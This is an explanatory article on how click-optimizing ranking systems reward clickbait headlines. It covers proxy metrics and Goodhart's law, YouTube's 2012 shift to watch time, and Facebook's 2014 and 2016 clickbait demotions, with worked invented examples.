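# Clickbait as a product of ranking algorithms that optimize engagement

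## What clickbait is and how ranking by clicks rewards it

Clickbait is a headline, title or thumbnail (a video's preview picture) that attracts clicks by withholding key information or exaggerating what follows. It is common on websites funded by advertising and on platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, where software called a ranking system decides which items each person sees. The system scores items for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Many ranking systems have scored items by how likely the user was to click on them. Users click based on the headline, title or thumbnail, and they find out whether the article or video matches it only after the click has been recorded.

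In *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016), Facebook researchers Peysakhovich and Hendrix use withholding and exaggeration as criteria for sorting headlines. A headline withholds when it leaves out information that a reader needs to understand what the article is about. Their example is "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet", which does not name the person. A headline exaggerates when it creates misleading expectations, as "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" does if apples only harm people who eat too many every day. A headline can do either without the other, so from 2017 Facebook looked for each with a separate signal, according to its *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (2017).

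Some people in the trade define clickbait more narrowly. Ben Smith, then editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed, argued in 2014 that a headline is clickbait only if it is dishonest, however eye-catching the wording. By that definition, many headlines that withhold information are not clickbait. The article about the red carpet, for example, does eventually say who fell.

Withholding information works through the curiosity gap, the difference between what a headline tells readers and what it makes them want to know. The idea comes from psychology. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) interpreted curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in their knowledge. Loewenstein wanted a theory that would explain why curiosity is intense, passes quickly, goes with impulsive behaviour and tends to disappoint once satisfied. All four traits fit a click on a withholding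 headline rather well. *The demand for and avoidance of information* points out that people will also make real sacrifices to learn things of no practical use to them, and a click takes almost no effort.

Many psychologists do not accept that curiosity is unpleasant, according to *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, but the idea of a knowledge gap has survived the dispute. For clickbait, the size of the gap matters more than whether it is unpleasant. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* describes two experiments in which participants chose whether to read or skip the chapters of an article. Those who learned that they already knew roughly a third of a chapter's content were more likely to read it than participants who got no such information. A good headline that withholds information therefore also reveals quite a lot. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin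 Le Quéré and Matias (2025) recount that the publisher Upworthy took a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" and renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and that it drew 17 million views.

Sensational headlines long predate ranking software. American newspapers of the 1890s used scandal and exaggeration to sell copies, a style that critics called yellow journalism. But an editor then learned mainly from total sales, could not easily tell how much one headline had contributed, and printed the same front page for everybody. Automated ranking quickly provides feedback on every item and distributes each one according to its score.

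### How a ranking system learns from clicks

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains how platforms usually choose what to show. When a person opens a feed, a fast, rough filter cuts the available items down to a few hundred candidates. The system then estimates how likely the person is to engage with each one. Engagement means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. The system bases its estimate on how similar users responded to similar items in the past. Users count as similar mainly when they have engaged with the same items, and items count as similar mainly when the same users have engaged with them.

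A new item has no such history, so the system relies on its content. In practice, this usually means the title and description, which are the parts clickbait writers work on.

Next the system sorts the candidates by their estimates and shows the person the top of the list. It records what the person does and uses that record as training data for later estimates. Engineers have to correct for position, because people pay more attention to items at the top. They also have to make the system show some items whose appeal is uncertain, or it would never collect data on who likes them. Small advantages grow in this loop. According to Narayanan, an item 10% more engaging than another from the same creator may end up with a hundred times the reach.

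X, the former Twitter, published the code of a ranker of this kind in January 2026. As heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes it, a model named Phoenix predicts how likely a user is to click on a post, like it, reply to it, share it or stay on it for a long time, and also how likely the user is to block or report its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

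score = w(click) × P(click) + w(like) × P(like) + … + w(report) × P(report)

Negative reactions such as blocks lower the score. The January release left out the weights, but *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added the working values on 13 August 2026. Copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like.

A system that ranks by clicks alone sets every weight except the one for clicks to zero. It orders items by predicted click-through rate, the share of people shown an item who click on it. YouTube ranked videos this way until 2012, and Wang (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, calls click-through prediction the gold standard for personalised recommendation.

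The following numbers are invented. Two headlines lead to articles on the same story, and the system shows each of them 1,000 times.

| Per 1,000 showings (invented) | Informative headline | Withholding headline |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 40 | 100 |
| Click-through rate | 4% | 10% |
| Satisfied readers | 24 | 15 |
| Disappointed readers | 16 | 85 |

Ranking by clicks puts the headline that withholds information first, because it gets 100 clicks per 1,000 showings and the informative one gets 40. A system that could count satisfied readers would choose the informative headline, which satisfies 24 readers per 1,000 showings instead of 15. The click-based system is working correctly, since more people do click the headline it ranks first. Over a million more showings, choosing that headline over the informative one produces 60,000 more clicks, 9,000 fewer satisfied readers and 69,000 more disappointed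 ones. The extra clicks are then added to the training data as successes, so similar headlines start with a higher predicted click rate.

El-Arini and Tang (2014), who worked at Facebook, described the same loop there in *News Feed FYI*. Click-baiting posts got many clicks, so the feed showed them to more people and placed them higher, although readers in a survey mostly preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to click. Wang proposed correcting for this within the prediction itself. The method estimates how likely a click would be if an item consisted only of what users see beforehand, such as its title and cover, and uses that estimate to reduce the direct effect of those features on the score. On real datasets, this improved users' satisfaction after the click.

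### How creators respond

The invented example holds the headlines fixed. In practice, writers and video makers watch what the system promotes and adjust to it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled that adjustment as a game. Two or more creators each make one item and choose how much quality (q) and bait (b) to put into it. Readers value quality and dislike bait, but quality costs more to produce. A reader then arrives, and the platform shows the highest-scoring item that this reader would be willing to consume. The creator of that item earns 1, and every creator pays their own production costs whether or not their item is shown. The three researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no creator could do better by changing strategy alone.

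The paper's linear example is about retweets on Twitter. A creator can earn them through slow work such as fact-checking, or by slipping in a few offensive or sensational words. With one choice of constants the example reads:

- score: q + b
- creator's cost: q + 0.1b
- reader's benefit: q − b/2 + 1

The score gives bait and quality equal weight, but bait takes the creator a tenth as much effort. An item with neither bait nor quality gives the reader a benefit of 1, and readers skip any item whose benefit to them would be below zero.

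Suppose two creators each spend 0.8. The first puts it all into quality (q = 0.8, b = 0), so the item scores 0.8 and gives the reader a benefit of 1.8. The second spends the same 0.8 on q = 0.5 and b = 3. That item scores 3.5 and gives the reader a benefit of exactly 0, just enough that the reader doesn't refuse it. The platform shows the baited item because its score is higher.

The winner invests in quality because, with b = 3, the reader would leave if q were below 0.5. Once bait passes 2, each further unit of it needs half a unit of quality to hold the reader. Immorlica and colleagues prove more generally that, in equilibrium, an item with more bait than another has at least as much quality. The proof assumes that all readers tolerate bait equally and that producing bait takes resources. Where tolerance differs, the pattern holds among items that target the same kind of reader, but it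 can fail across the whole collection.

If readers are alike and the baseline benefit is high enough, the average quality they consume falls as bait becomes more costly to produce. Creators must keep up with their rivals' scores, and spending more on bait leaves them less to spend on quality. In the example, no creator will spend more than 1, the value of winning. The highest quality a creator can then reach is 1 when bait is free, about 0.67 when it costs 0.1 per unit, and about 0.33 when it costs 0.25. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform that publishes its metric makes the metric easier to game, and may thereby improve what people read.

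Ranking by engagement can also serve readers worse than picking items at random. Under random choice, neither bait nor extra quality improves a creator's chances, so in the example creators put effort into neither and readers get the baseline benefit of 1. Ranking by engagement makes creators compete with bait, which reduces this benefit, to zero among the high-scoring items. The theorem requires identical readers and a baseline above zero. The result depends heavily on the second condition, which assumes that items made without effort are still worth reading. If the baseline is zero or lower, both methods leave readers with nothing. The paper also constructs cases with two kinds of reader, in a version of the model about watch time. Engagement ranking serves readers better in a case where the two kinds have fairly similar tolerance for bait, and random choice does in a case where their tolerance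 differs more.

Even a platform that cares only about engagement may get less of it by ranking by engagement. The paper constructs a case in which two creators can add bait without effort and many groups of readers differ widely in their tolerance for it. Each creator can in practice aim at only one group, expects few readers, and so puts in little effort. Ranking by quality would then produce more engagement than ranking by engagement does, which cannot happen when readers are identical.

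The evidence from real posts is thin. Immorlica and colleagues tested only the claim that bait and quality rise together, using an existing survey in which 1,730 people rated the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in their chronological one. They used the anger a reader saw in a tweet, on a scale from 0 to 4, as a proxy for bait, and the tweet's number of favourites (likes) as a proxy for quality. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.13 in the personalised feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. For non-political tweets in chronological feeds it was 0.004, indistinguishable from zero.

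The paper suggests that participants may have used the anger scale differently, which would blur a real relationship. A more serious problem is that a favourite is itself a form of engagement, so if angry tweets attract favourites, the same correlations would appear even if quality plays no part. The correlations also appear for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, for which the paper acknowledges that the model gives no clear interpretation.

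The model's account of how readers decide what to consume is doubtful for clickbait, because it assumes they know how much quality and bait an item contains before they consume it. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, but a headline that withholds information works by denying readers that knowledge. El-Arini and Tang treated a quick return to Facebook after a click as a sign that people had not found what they wanted, which those people had evidently learned only by clicking.

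The paper does not cover the case where readers cannot judge in advance, but its formulas make that case easy to work out. A creator with 0.8 to spend now puts everything into bait, with q = 0, b = 8, a score of 8 and a reader's benefit of −3. Bait and quality no longer rise together, because bait needs no quality to hold the reader. Reducing the spending that bait requires does not help either, because creators put nothing into quality as long as the same spending on bait raises the score more. The argument for publishing the metric therefore does not carry over to clickbait. The comparison with random choice also becomes less favorable, with a reader's benefit of −3 against 1.

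Immorlica and colleagues sketch a variant for clicks, with YouTube as the example, in which readers whose benefit falls below zero quit the platform. This again limits bait. The limit is probably slow and poorly targeted, since people leave after many disappointments and honest creators lose them as an audience too.

### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

In all of these cases, the click stands in for whether the reader was glad to have clicked, which server logs don't record. This makes the click a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the harder-to-measure thing its designers want. Platforms find proxies practical because, as Narayanan explains, a goal such as keeping users happy over the years gives a system no guidance on which post to show one person at one moment, whereas feedback on engagement arrives for every post.

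The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) states it as "when a metric becomes a goal, it ceases to be a good metric", and applies it to recommender systems, which are ranking systems that choose items for people who have not searched for them. Most of these systems optimise things that are easy to measure, such as clicks or time spent. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) call clickbait one of the earliest recognised examples of misalignment in such systems. They treat it as an instance of the value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system act on the values of those it works for. Newer examples involve other kinds of engagement. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study that found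 X's feed treats outrage as if it were interest.

Clicks and satisfaction can diverge in two ways. In the invented example, the system selects, from existing headlines, the one whose clicks overstate its worth, and nobody changes their behavior in response to the metric. In the game, creators produce more such items because the metric rewards them. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) calls this kind of reaction adversarial Goodhart and finds it in early web search, where engines treated the match between a query and a page's text as a sign of relevance, and site owners rewrote their pages to match.

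*On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* doubts that secrecy can protect a ranking proxy against a large number of intelligent adversaries. It suggests instead using proxies that are simple and hard to optimise for, for example because the people who want to game them control very little of what they measure. Click-through rate is easy to optimise for, because people see mainly a title and a thumbnail before clicking, and the creator controls both.

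## YouTube's change from clicks to watch time in 2012

Until March 2012, YouTube chose which videos to recommend largely by counting clicks. It then made watch time the main signal. A spokeswoman said the purpose was to reduce deceptive clickbait (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*). Nearly all the public evidence about the change comes from YouTube itself, through its announcements and Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director for search and recommendations.

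### The system of 2011

When Goodrow took over in early 2011, the team valued video views above everything else. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) recounts that the engineers applied machine learning to the recommendation system and set it to maximise clicks. Views surged, and at first the team took this for a success. Then they found that many viewers hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing the longer ones.

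Goodrow's example is a user who searches for footage of a recent fight. YouTube might recommend a video with a punch in the thumbnail and a title about a knockout. The user clicks and finds a man in his living room talking about the punch, so the user leaves and tries another video, then perhaps several more. The system counted each click as a success, so a search that went badly could add more to the total than one that found the footage on the first click.

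### The changes of 2012

On 15 March 2012, YouTube first changed how it ranked the videos suggested on its homepage and beside the player. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, the company compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. It said that time watched was one of the best indicators of engagement it had found, and that engagement would now be the main signal, with clicks as a lesser one.

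In August, YouTube explained its reasoning to creators in a post titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The earlier ranking had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and the post gave thumbnails of cleavage as an example. The new ranking favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on YouTube, including time spent on later videos. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. It also had commercial reasons, since it wanted to grow and the average household watched several hours of television a day. Longer viewing also leaves room for more advertisements, which pay both YouTube and the creators.

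YouTube extended the change to search in October. It reported that experiments with the new search ranking had produced "less clicking, more watching", but gave no figures. The day before, it had added watch time reports to the statistics that creators see for their own videos, so they could follow the new metric as closely as they had followed views.

Some creators had already begun adjusting to the change. One group shortened their videos to raise retention, the percentage of a video that the average viewer watches, while another lengthened theirs, hoping to gain more watch time. YouTube told both groups that this might backfire, because the system was optimising for a video's contribution to the whole viewing session.

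Suppose one viewer watches all of a two-minute sketch and then leaves the site, while another watches six minutes of a ten-minute lecture and then ten minutes of other videos. The sketch has 100% retention and the lecture only 60%, but the sketch led to two minutes of viewing and the lecture to sixteen. Cutting the lecture to its best three minutes would raise its retention without making anyone stay longer. Padding the sketch would not help either if viewers got bored and left, which was YouTube's argument against making videos longer. This argument was weaker than the one against shortening them, because YouTube said only that longer videos do not necessarily produce more watch time. A creator who can hold an audience for twenty minutes still has an advantage over one who can hold it for three.

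### How a system can predict watch time

To rank videos by watch time, YouTube has to estimate it before the viewer clicks. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes how Google did this a few years after the change. The system used one neural network to pick candidate videos and a second to rank them. Google trained the second on past showings, most of which had not led to a click.

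A common way to predict clicks is logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the odds are the number of showings with a click divided by the number without one. Covington and Adams kept the method but changed how much each showing counts. A showing without a click counts as 1. A showing with a click counts as the time the person then spent watching. The odds that the network learns become:

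odds = total time watched ÷ number of showings without a click

Because most showings get no click, the denominator is close to the total number of showings. The result is therefore close to the average watch time per showing, which is the quantity the system needs.

The following figures are invented. They apply the click-through rates from the earlier example of two headlines, 10% and 4%, to two videos about a fight.

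| Per 1,000 showings (invented) | Man talking about the fight | Footage of the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average time watched per click | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total time watched | 50 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Odds when every showing counts as 1 | 100 ÷ 900 = 0.11 | 40 ÷ 960 = 0.04 |
| Odds when clicks count as minutes watched | 50 ÷ 900 = 0.06 | 200 ÷ 960 = 0.21 |
| Actual minutes watched per showing | 0.05 | 0.20 |

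The video of the man in the living room ranks first when all clicks have equal weight, but the footage ranks first when clicks are weighted by minutes watched. With that weighting, the learned odds are 0.06 for the man and 0.21 for the footage, close to the true averages of 0.05 and 0.20.

Clicks still matter a lot in this method, since the time watched per showing is the click-through rate multiplied by the average time watched per click. The man in the living room would match the footage if he could hold each viewer for two minutes, even though the footage holds them for five. A creator with a misleading thumbnail can therefore make up much of the difference by delaying viewers' disappointment, for example by hinting that the footage is coming up. The method also counts only the time people spend on the video itself, whereas the target YouTube described to creators in 2012 included whatever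 they watched next.

### What happened to views, watch time and income

Views fell by about 20% in a single day in March 2012. Goodrow told Business Insider that he alternated between pride and panic until he saw from the data that as many people were visiting the site as before and that watch time was rising significantly. YouTube told creators in August that watch time across the site had increased immediately and kept rising. Business Insider also cites the trade magazine AdWeek, which reported that average watch time had reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. By 2015, YouTube claimed that watch time was growing 50% a year.

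Some creators lost much of their audience and advertising income. A few called to say that something on YouTube must be broken. Goodrow recalls one caller who had quit his job to make videos, could no longer pay his mortgage and expected to need a job again. Goodrow says the man's videos were misleading, though he concedes that the man did not use that word.

The new ranking very probably caused the sudden fall in views, since few other causes could remove a fifth of a site's views overnight. The longer comparisons are much weaker evidence. The AdWeek figures compare May 2012 with the year before, so the rise may have started months before the March change, and other changes to the site or its audience may have contributed. A controlled experiment that gave some viewers the old ranking and others the new one would separate these causes. YouTube ran experiments on search but published only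 the direction of the result.

Better figures on watch time would still not show that viewers were more satisfied. A system that ranks by watch time should increase watch time, just as the 2011 system increased clicks when engineers set it to maximise them, an increase the team mistook for success. YouTube also did not publish any count of misleading thumbnails before and after the change. Some of the missing views were surely clicks that people would have regretted, but others may have been clicks on honest short videos that longer ones had displaced.

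### Criticism of watch time and YouTube's replies

Watch time, like clicks, is a proxy metric, and critics inside and outside the company said that it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Such a video may deliver what its title promises and hold its audience to the end. Ranking by watch time then does not lower its rank, however bad its effects.

YouTube responded partly by measuring more than watch time. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company had changed the recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. People familiar with the company's plans also described two newer internal metrics. One measured all the time people spent on YouTube, including on comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people looking at their phones, but in April 2019 YouTube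 had not yet decided how it would work.

In a 2021 post for YouTube, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Goodrow wrote that the company did not want viewers to regret the time they spent watching. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. Time spent on a video counts as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers. It tests the model against real answers kept out of the training data.

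Survey answers are a more direct measure of satisfaction than clicks or minutes watched, and they can identify viewers who sat through ten minutes of hints and got nothing. YouTube checks its model against answers it holds back, but these come only from people who chose to respond, so YouTube cannot use them to tell whether the model is wrong about people who never do.

Surveys also do little about the videos that worried the critics. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studies YouTube, told Bergen and Shaw that loyal fans give their favourite channels very high ratings. Her example was Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose five most recent videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Ratings can also be misleadingly low, as when many users disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against its policies towards creators.

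YouTube also responded by demoting some videos, which lowers their place in recommendations without removing them. In 2015, the company noticed sensational tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. In 2019, it began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. YouTube expected the 2019 change to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site, including promotions of phony miracle cures. It relies on classifiers, which are programs that learn to categorize videos from examples labelled by human evaluators. When evaluators judge how far to trust a video on news or another factual subject, they consider, among other things, whether it delivers on its promise.

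When YouTube demoted "salacious or tabloid-type content", watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with when it set no limits. The comparison makes this better evidence than the before-and-after figures of 2012, although YouTube has not published how it set up the test. The result also means that a ranking system built largely around watch time had been promoting videos that reduced it. Such videos may hold people for a few minutes but make them less inclined to stay or come back, which a prediction about a single video would miss. The effect was small, and the demotion concerned the subject and tone of videos more than misleading titles.

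Goodrow also denied that borderline videos are more engaging than others on average. He noted that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views each than videos that say it is round. But views depend on how often YouTube shows a video, so they are a poor guide to how engaging viewers find it.

### Wilson's study of click-through rates

The economist Linus Wilson doubted that clicks had become less important. YouTube began giving creators the click-through rates of their own videos in 2018, and in *Clickbait Works! The secret to getting views with the YouTube algorithm*, Wilson (2019) used these data to test what predicts a new video's views relative to its channel's subscriber count. Click-through rate was by far the best predictor, and the benefit of increasing it was between 71 and 318 times as large as the benefit of increasing watch time per view. In the journal version, *The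 relative importance of click-through rates (CTR) versus watch time*, Wilson (2022) again found a significant link between views and click-through rate, and little or no link between views and watch time or retention.

The abstracts of both versions omit the number of videos and channels Wilson studied. The sample cannot be a random selection from YouTube, because outsiders see click-through rates only for channels whose owners share them. The ratio of 71 to 318 is also hard to interpret because it depends on the units, and one percentage point of click-through rate is not comparable to one second of viewing.

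More importantly, Wilson used linear regression on existing videos, which can find an association but cannot by itself establish a cause. A topic in the news may raise both the share of people who click on a video and the number of people YouTube shows it to, and the working paper did find that newsworthy topics brought more views. Part of the association is also arithmetic, because the views a video gets from recommendations equal its showings multiplied by its click-through rate. Even if YouTube ignored clicks and showed every video equally often, videos with higher click-through rates would still have more views.

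The result is compatible with YouTube's account. The company never said that it had stopped using clicks, and in the post, Goodrow still calls a click a strong indication that the viewer will be satisfied. The method in Covington and Adams's paper would also favour videos with high click-through rates, provided people went on to watch them. The data in Wilson's working paper don't fully support its title, because a high click-through rate doesn't prove that a video is clickbait. An accurate title on a subject many people care about will also get one.

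### YouTube's current treatment of titles and thumbnails

YouTube now also uses watch time to choose titles and thumbnails. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, creators can test up to three versions on the same video. YouTube shows the versions to different viewers over the same period, usually for no more than two weeks, and then shows everyone the version with the highest watch time. If there is no clear winner, the first version stays. YouTube says it does not choose by click-through rate because a good title helps people avoid wasting time on the wrong video. Many testing tools from other companies do use click-through rate, so they may pick a different winner.

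Ranking by watch time penalises a false promise if viewers leave when they discover it, but it penalises exaggeration less. If two titles for the same video are shown equally often, one that gets twice as many clicks produces more total watch time as long as it cuts the average viewing time by less than half. A creator can therefore still gain by overselling a video that people are fairly willing to watch.

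In addition to ranking videos, YouTube has rules against the worst clickbait. An apparently older version of its *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* already prohibited titles and thumbnails that lead viewers to expect something the video does not include. In December 2024, YouTube (2024) announced stricter enforcement against "egregious clickbait", starting in India. One of its examples was a title announcing the president's resignation on a video that does not discuss any resignation. YouTube said it was especially concerned about breaking news and current events. At first, it would remove offending videos without giving the channel a strike (a formal penalty), so that creators had time to adjust.

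YouTube's current *Spam Policy* prohibits "malicious clickbait", which it defines as maliciously misleading titles, thumbnails, descriptions or imagery that trick people into clicking on a video that does not deliver what it promised. Its example is a video whose title offers a full sports match but which contains only a clip. This is similar to Goodrow's fight footage, which the ranking system would have promoted in 2011. YouTube may now remove the video, stop paying the channel or give it a strike, and three strikes within 90 days can end the channel. The rule covers only videos that do not deliver what they promised, so a title that merely withholds information does not violate it.

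YouTube also sets conditions for the channels it pays, and it rewrote its guidance on those conditions in July 2026. The new guidance has a category called "Unsatisfying or Off-putting Content", which comes close to describing clickbait without using the word. It includes videos that rely heavily on emotionally manipulative formulas or appear designed to shock or surprise people "for the sole purpose of getting views". YouTube's examples include series about animals in exaggerated distress and realistic images that trick viewers into believing that a celebrity has died. Reviewers may look at a channel's titles and thumbnails as well as its videos.

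Although the wording has changed, Matt Halprin, YouTube's vice president of trust and safety, said that the underlying policy had not, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*. The previous version already required creators to make videos for people's enjoyment or education and not solely to get views, but its section on inauthentic content dealt with repetition and mass production. The new version adds a separate category for shock and emotional manipulation. This category affects only whether a channel earns money, and the videos can stay on YouTube if they follow its other rules.

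## Facebook's demotions of clickbait in 2014 and 2016

YouTube dealt with clickbait by ranking videos on watch time instead of clicks. Facebook kept clicks as one of its ranking signals but tried to identify and demote clickbait posts. From August 2014 it looked at what readers did after a click, and from August 2016 it also looked at the wording of headlines.

El-Arini and Tang gave two reasons for the 2014 change. Clickbait that rose in the feed because people clicked on it could crowd out posts from the friends and Pages (public profiles of organizations such as publishers and companies) that people cared about. People in Facebook's survey had also preferred the more informative headlines 80% of the time.

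The 80% figure is a share of answers, but Ingram (2016), in *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*, reported it as a share of readers. A survey in which everyone sometimes preferred clickbait could produce the same figure. El-Arini and Tang did not give the questions or the number of respondents. Ingram also asked whether Facebook should go by what people do or by what they say they want. The signals that Facebook added in 2014 were still based on behavior, specifically what people did after clicking.

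### The two signals of 2014

One signal was how long people spent away from Facebook after clicking a link, since a quick return suggested that the article had disappointed them. The other was the number of people who clicked compared with the number who liked, commented on or shared the post. If many people clicked but few responded, Facebook inferred that they had not found the article valuable.

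The following invented figures extend the earlier example of two headlines.

| Per 1,000 showings (invented) | Informative headline | Withholding headline |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 40 | 100 |
| Readers who come straight back | 8 | 70 |
| Readers who stay on the article | 32 | 30 |
| Likes, comments and shares | 4 | 2 |
| Clicks per like, comment or share | 10 | 50 |

The withholding headline gets 100 clicks and the informative one gets 40. Without the readers who came straight back, the informative headline leads by 32 to 30. It also gets one like, comment or share for every 10 clicks, compared with one for every 50 for the withholding headline. Facebook did not say how quickly a reader had to return to be counted or how much weight it gave either signal, so a real post with the withholding headline's figures might still have ranked higher.

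Critics immediately objected to the time signal, arguing that readers also return to Facebook quickly after reading short, useful news. The trade publication Digiday pointed out in 2014 that Quartz articles were about 400 words long, USA Today's For the Win aimed for 300 or fewer, and The Onion had just published a 153-word story. Matt Galligan of Circa, a news service built around brevity, called Facebook's reasoning short-sighted.

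Whether the objection holds depends on the threshold. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the Onion story's 153 words take nearly 40 seconds to read. Tony Haile, the chief executive of Chartbeat, which measures how long readers spend on articles, said most page views get less than 15 seconds of attention and thought Facebook's threshold was probably rather low. If it was a few seconds, Facebook would not have counted a reader who finished the Onion story as disappointed, but it would have counted a reader who wanted only a football score, found it in the first line and left.

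The time signal can also miss clickbait. Upworthy, the publisher whose retitled video drew 17 million views, told Digiday that it welcomed the change. It measured its audience in "attention minutes" and reported 300,000 for each post it published to Facebook. Many in that audience may have been glad they clicked, but a publisher with poor material can also hold readers by putting the answer at the bottom of a long page, much as a YouTube creator can delay viewers' disappointment.

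The ratio of clicks to responses has other weaknesses. People may value an article about debt or a medical symptom but not want their friends to see that they liked it. Clickbait also often gets many responses. *Diving Deep into Clickbaits* (Rony, Hassan and Yousuf, 2017) used a classifier to identify clickbait among 1.67 million Facebook posts by 153 media organisations from 2014 to 2016. Posts with clickbait headlines generally got more reactions, comments and shares than other posts, except among broadcasters. The study had no data on clicks, so the clickbait posts may still have had fewer responses per click.

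A publisher can improve the ratio simply by asking readers for likes and shares. Publishers had reason to do so even without the 2014 signal, because these responses helped a post's ranking. In December 2017 Facebook began to demote such requests, which it called "engagement bait" (Chiou and Tucker, *Algorithms and Online News*, 2025).

### The phrase filter of 2016 and its revision

Peysakhovich and Hendrix said in August 2016 that the earlier change had helped, but that Pages still relied on clickbait headlines and people were still asking for clearer ones. Ingram counted the 2016 demotion as Facebook's fourth or fifth attempt to reduce clickbait in two years.

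Facebook began by sorting tens of thousands of headlines into clickbait and other headlines, using the two criteria described earlier, withholding and exaggeration. Team members reviewed thousands of headlines and checked one another's judgements. A program then searched for phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines and rare in the others. Many email spam filters work the same way.

Suppose "what happens next" appears in 200 of 10,000 clickbait headlines and in 2 of 10,000 others. The phrase is 100 times as common in clickbait, so finding it in a new headline is strong evidence that the headline is clickbait. The word "dog" might appear in 120 of the clickbait headlines and 100 of the others, so finding it would be very weak evidence. A typical spam filter combines such evidence from all the words in a message, but Facebook did not publish its own formula.

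In 2016 Facebook used the filter to identify Pages and web domains that consistently posted clickbait, and it ranked links from them lower rather than demoting single posts. Because the system tracked domains, a publisher could not avoid demotion by sharing the same site's articles from a new Page. A Page that stopped posting clickbait headlines would recover its normal ranking, which gave publishers a reason to change. However, a publisher with a good record could still run an occasional clickbait headline without penalty, and honest articles from a publisher with a bad record were demoted too.

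In May 2017, Facebook began to judge individual posts as well. Digiday noted that the 2016 filter had targeted content farms, which mass-produce cheap articles, and other disreputable publishers. The new version could also catch bad headlines from respected publishers.

Facebook also enlarged its collection to hundreds of thousands of headlines and scored withholding and exaggeration separately, because it had found that this detected each kind better. One example of withholding was "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…", while the example of exaggeration was a headline that called ginger tea the secret to everlasting youth. Headlines of these two kinds share few phrases, so when a program treats them as one category, the phrases typical of each make up a smaller share of the examples.

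### What behaviour and wording each miss

Signals based on behaviour work in any language, and they can catch a soberly worded headline on an article that does not contain what the headline led readers to expect. But Facebook can measure these signals only after it has shown the post to people and some of them have wasted their time on it. A filter based on wording can act before the first click, but it cannot detect whether the article matches the headline because it does not examine the article.

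The filter can therefore miss a false headline in plain language and may catch a harmless one. Social Media Today cited, as a doubtful case, a post that announced Google had a system for identifying objects in photos and then added "here's how it works". Rony and colleagues mention an article whose title, "The Top 10 Mistakes Of Entrepreneurs", is typical clickbait but whose content is reasonably good. Bilton (2017), writing for Nieman Lab, expected the filter to unnerve publishers, particularly those whose definition of clickbait differed from Facebook's.

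Publishers can adapt to a phrase filter more easily than to a signal based on how long readers stay on a page, because they only need to rewrite the headline rather than produce a better, or at least longer, article. Will Oremus, then Slate's senior technology writer, predicted in Science Friday's *People Don't Like Clickbait. You'll Never Believe Facebook's Reaction* (2016) that publishers would find new kinds of headline to lure people into poor articles. Facebook can retrain its filter on the new headlines, but only after publishers have used them often enough for a pattern to appear.

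Oremus also called clickbait in many ways a problem of Facebook's own making. He argued that news organisations had once depended on loyal subscribers and viewers, and that Facebook had created an economy in which they depended on clicks. Quartz's *Facebook can't kill clickbait* also blamed Facebook, and Ingram wrote that the company was fighting a monster it had helped to create. In its 2014 announcement, Facebook acknowledged that clicks moved clickbait up the feed, which supports much of this criticism. This does not show that clickbait would have been rare without Facebook, and Oremus conceded that it might have appeared on some other platform.

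Oremus and Bilton suspected that Facebook was acting partly in its own interest. Bilton thought people would be more likely to stay on Facebook if fewer links duped them. Oremus pointed out that readers who learn everything from a headline have no reason to leave Facebook. This suspicion fits the 2016 filter better than the 2014 time signal, which favoured articles that kept people away from Facebook for longer.

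### Evidence on traffic and headlines

Facebook did not say in any of its three announcements how much clickbait a change had removed. In an independent study, *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) compared what German newspapers posted on Facebook with their print editions, which Facebook's ranking should not affect. After Facebook's updates of December 2013 and August 2014, the newspapers posted about 30% more news on substantive political issues.

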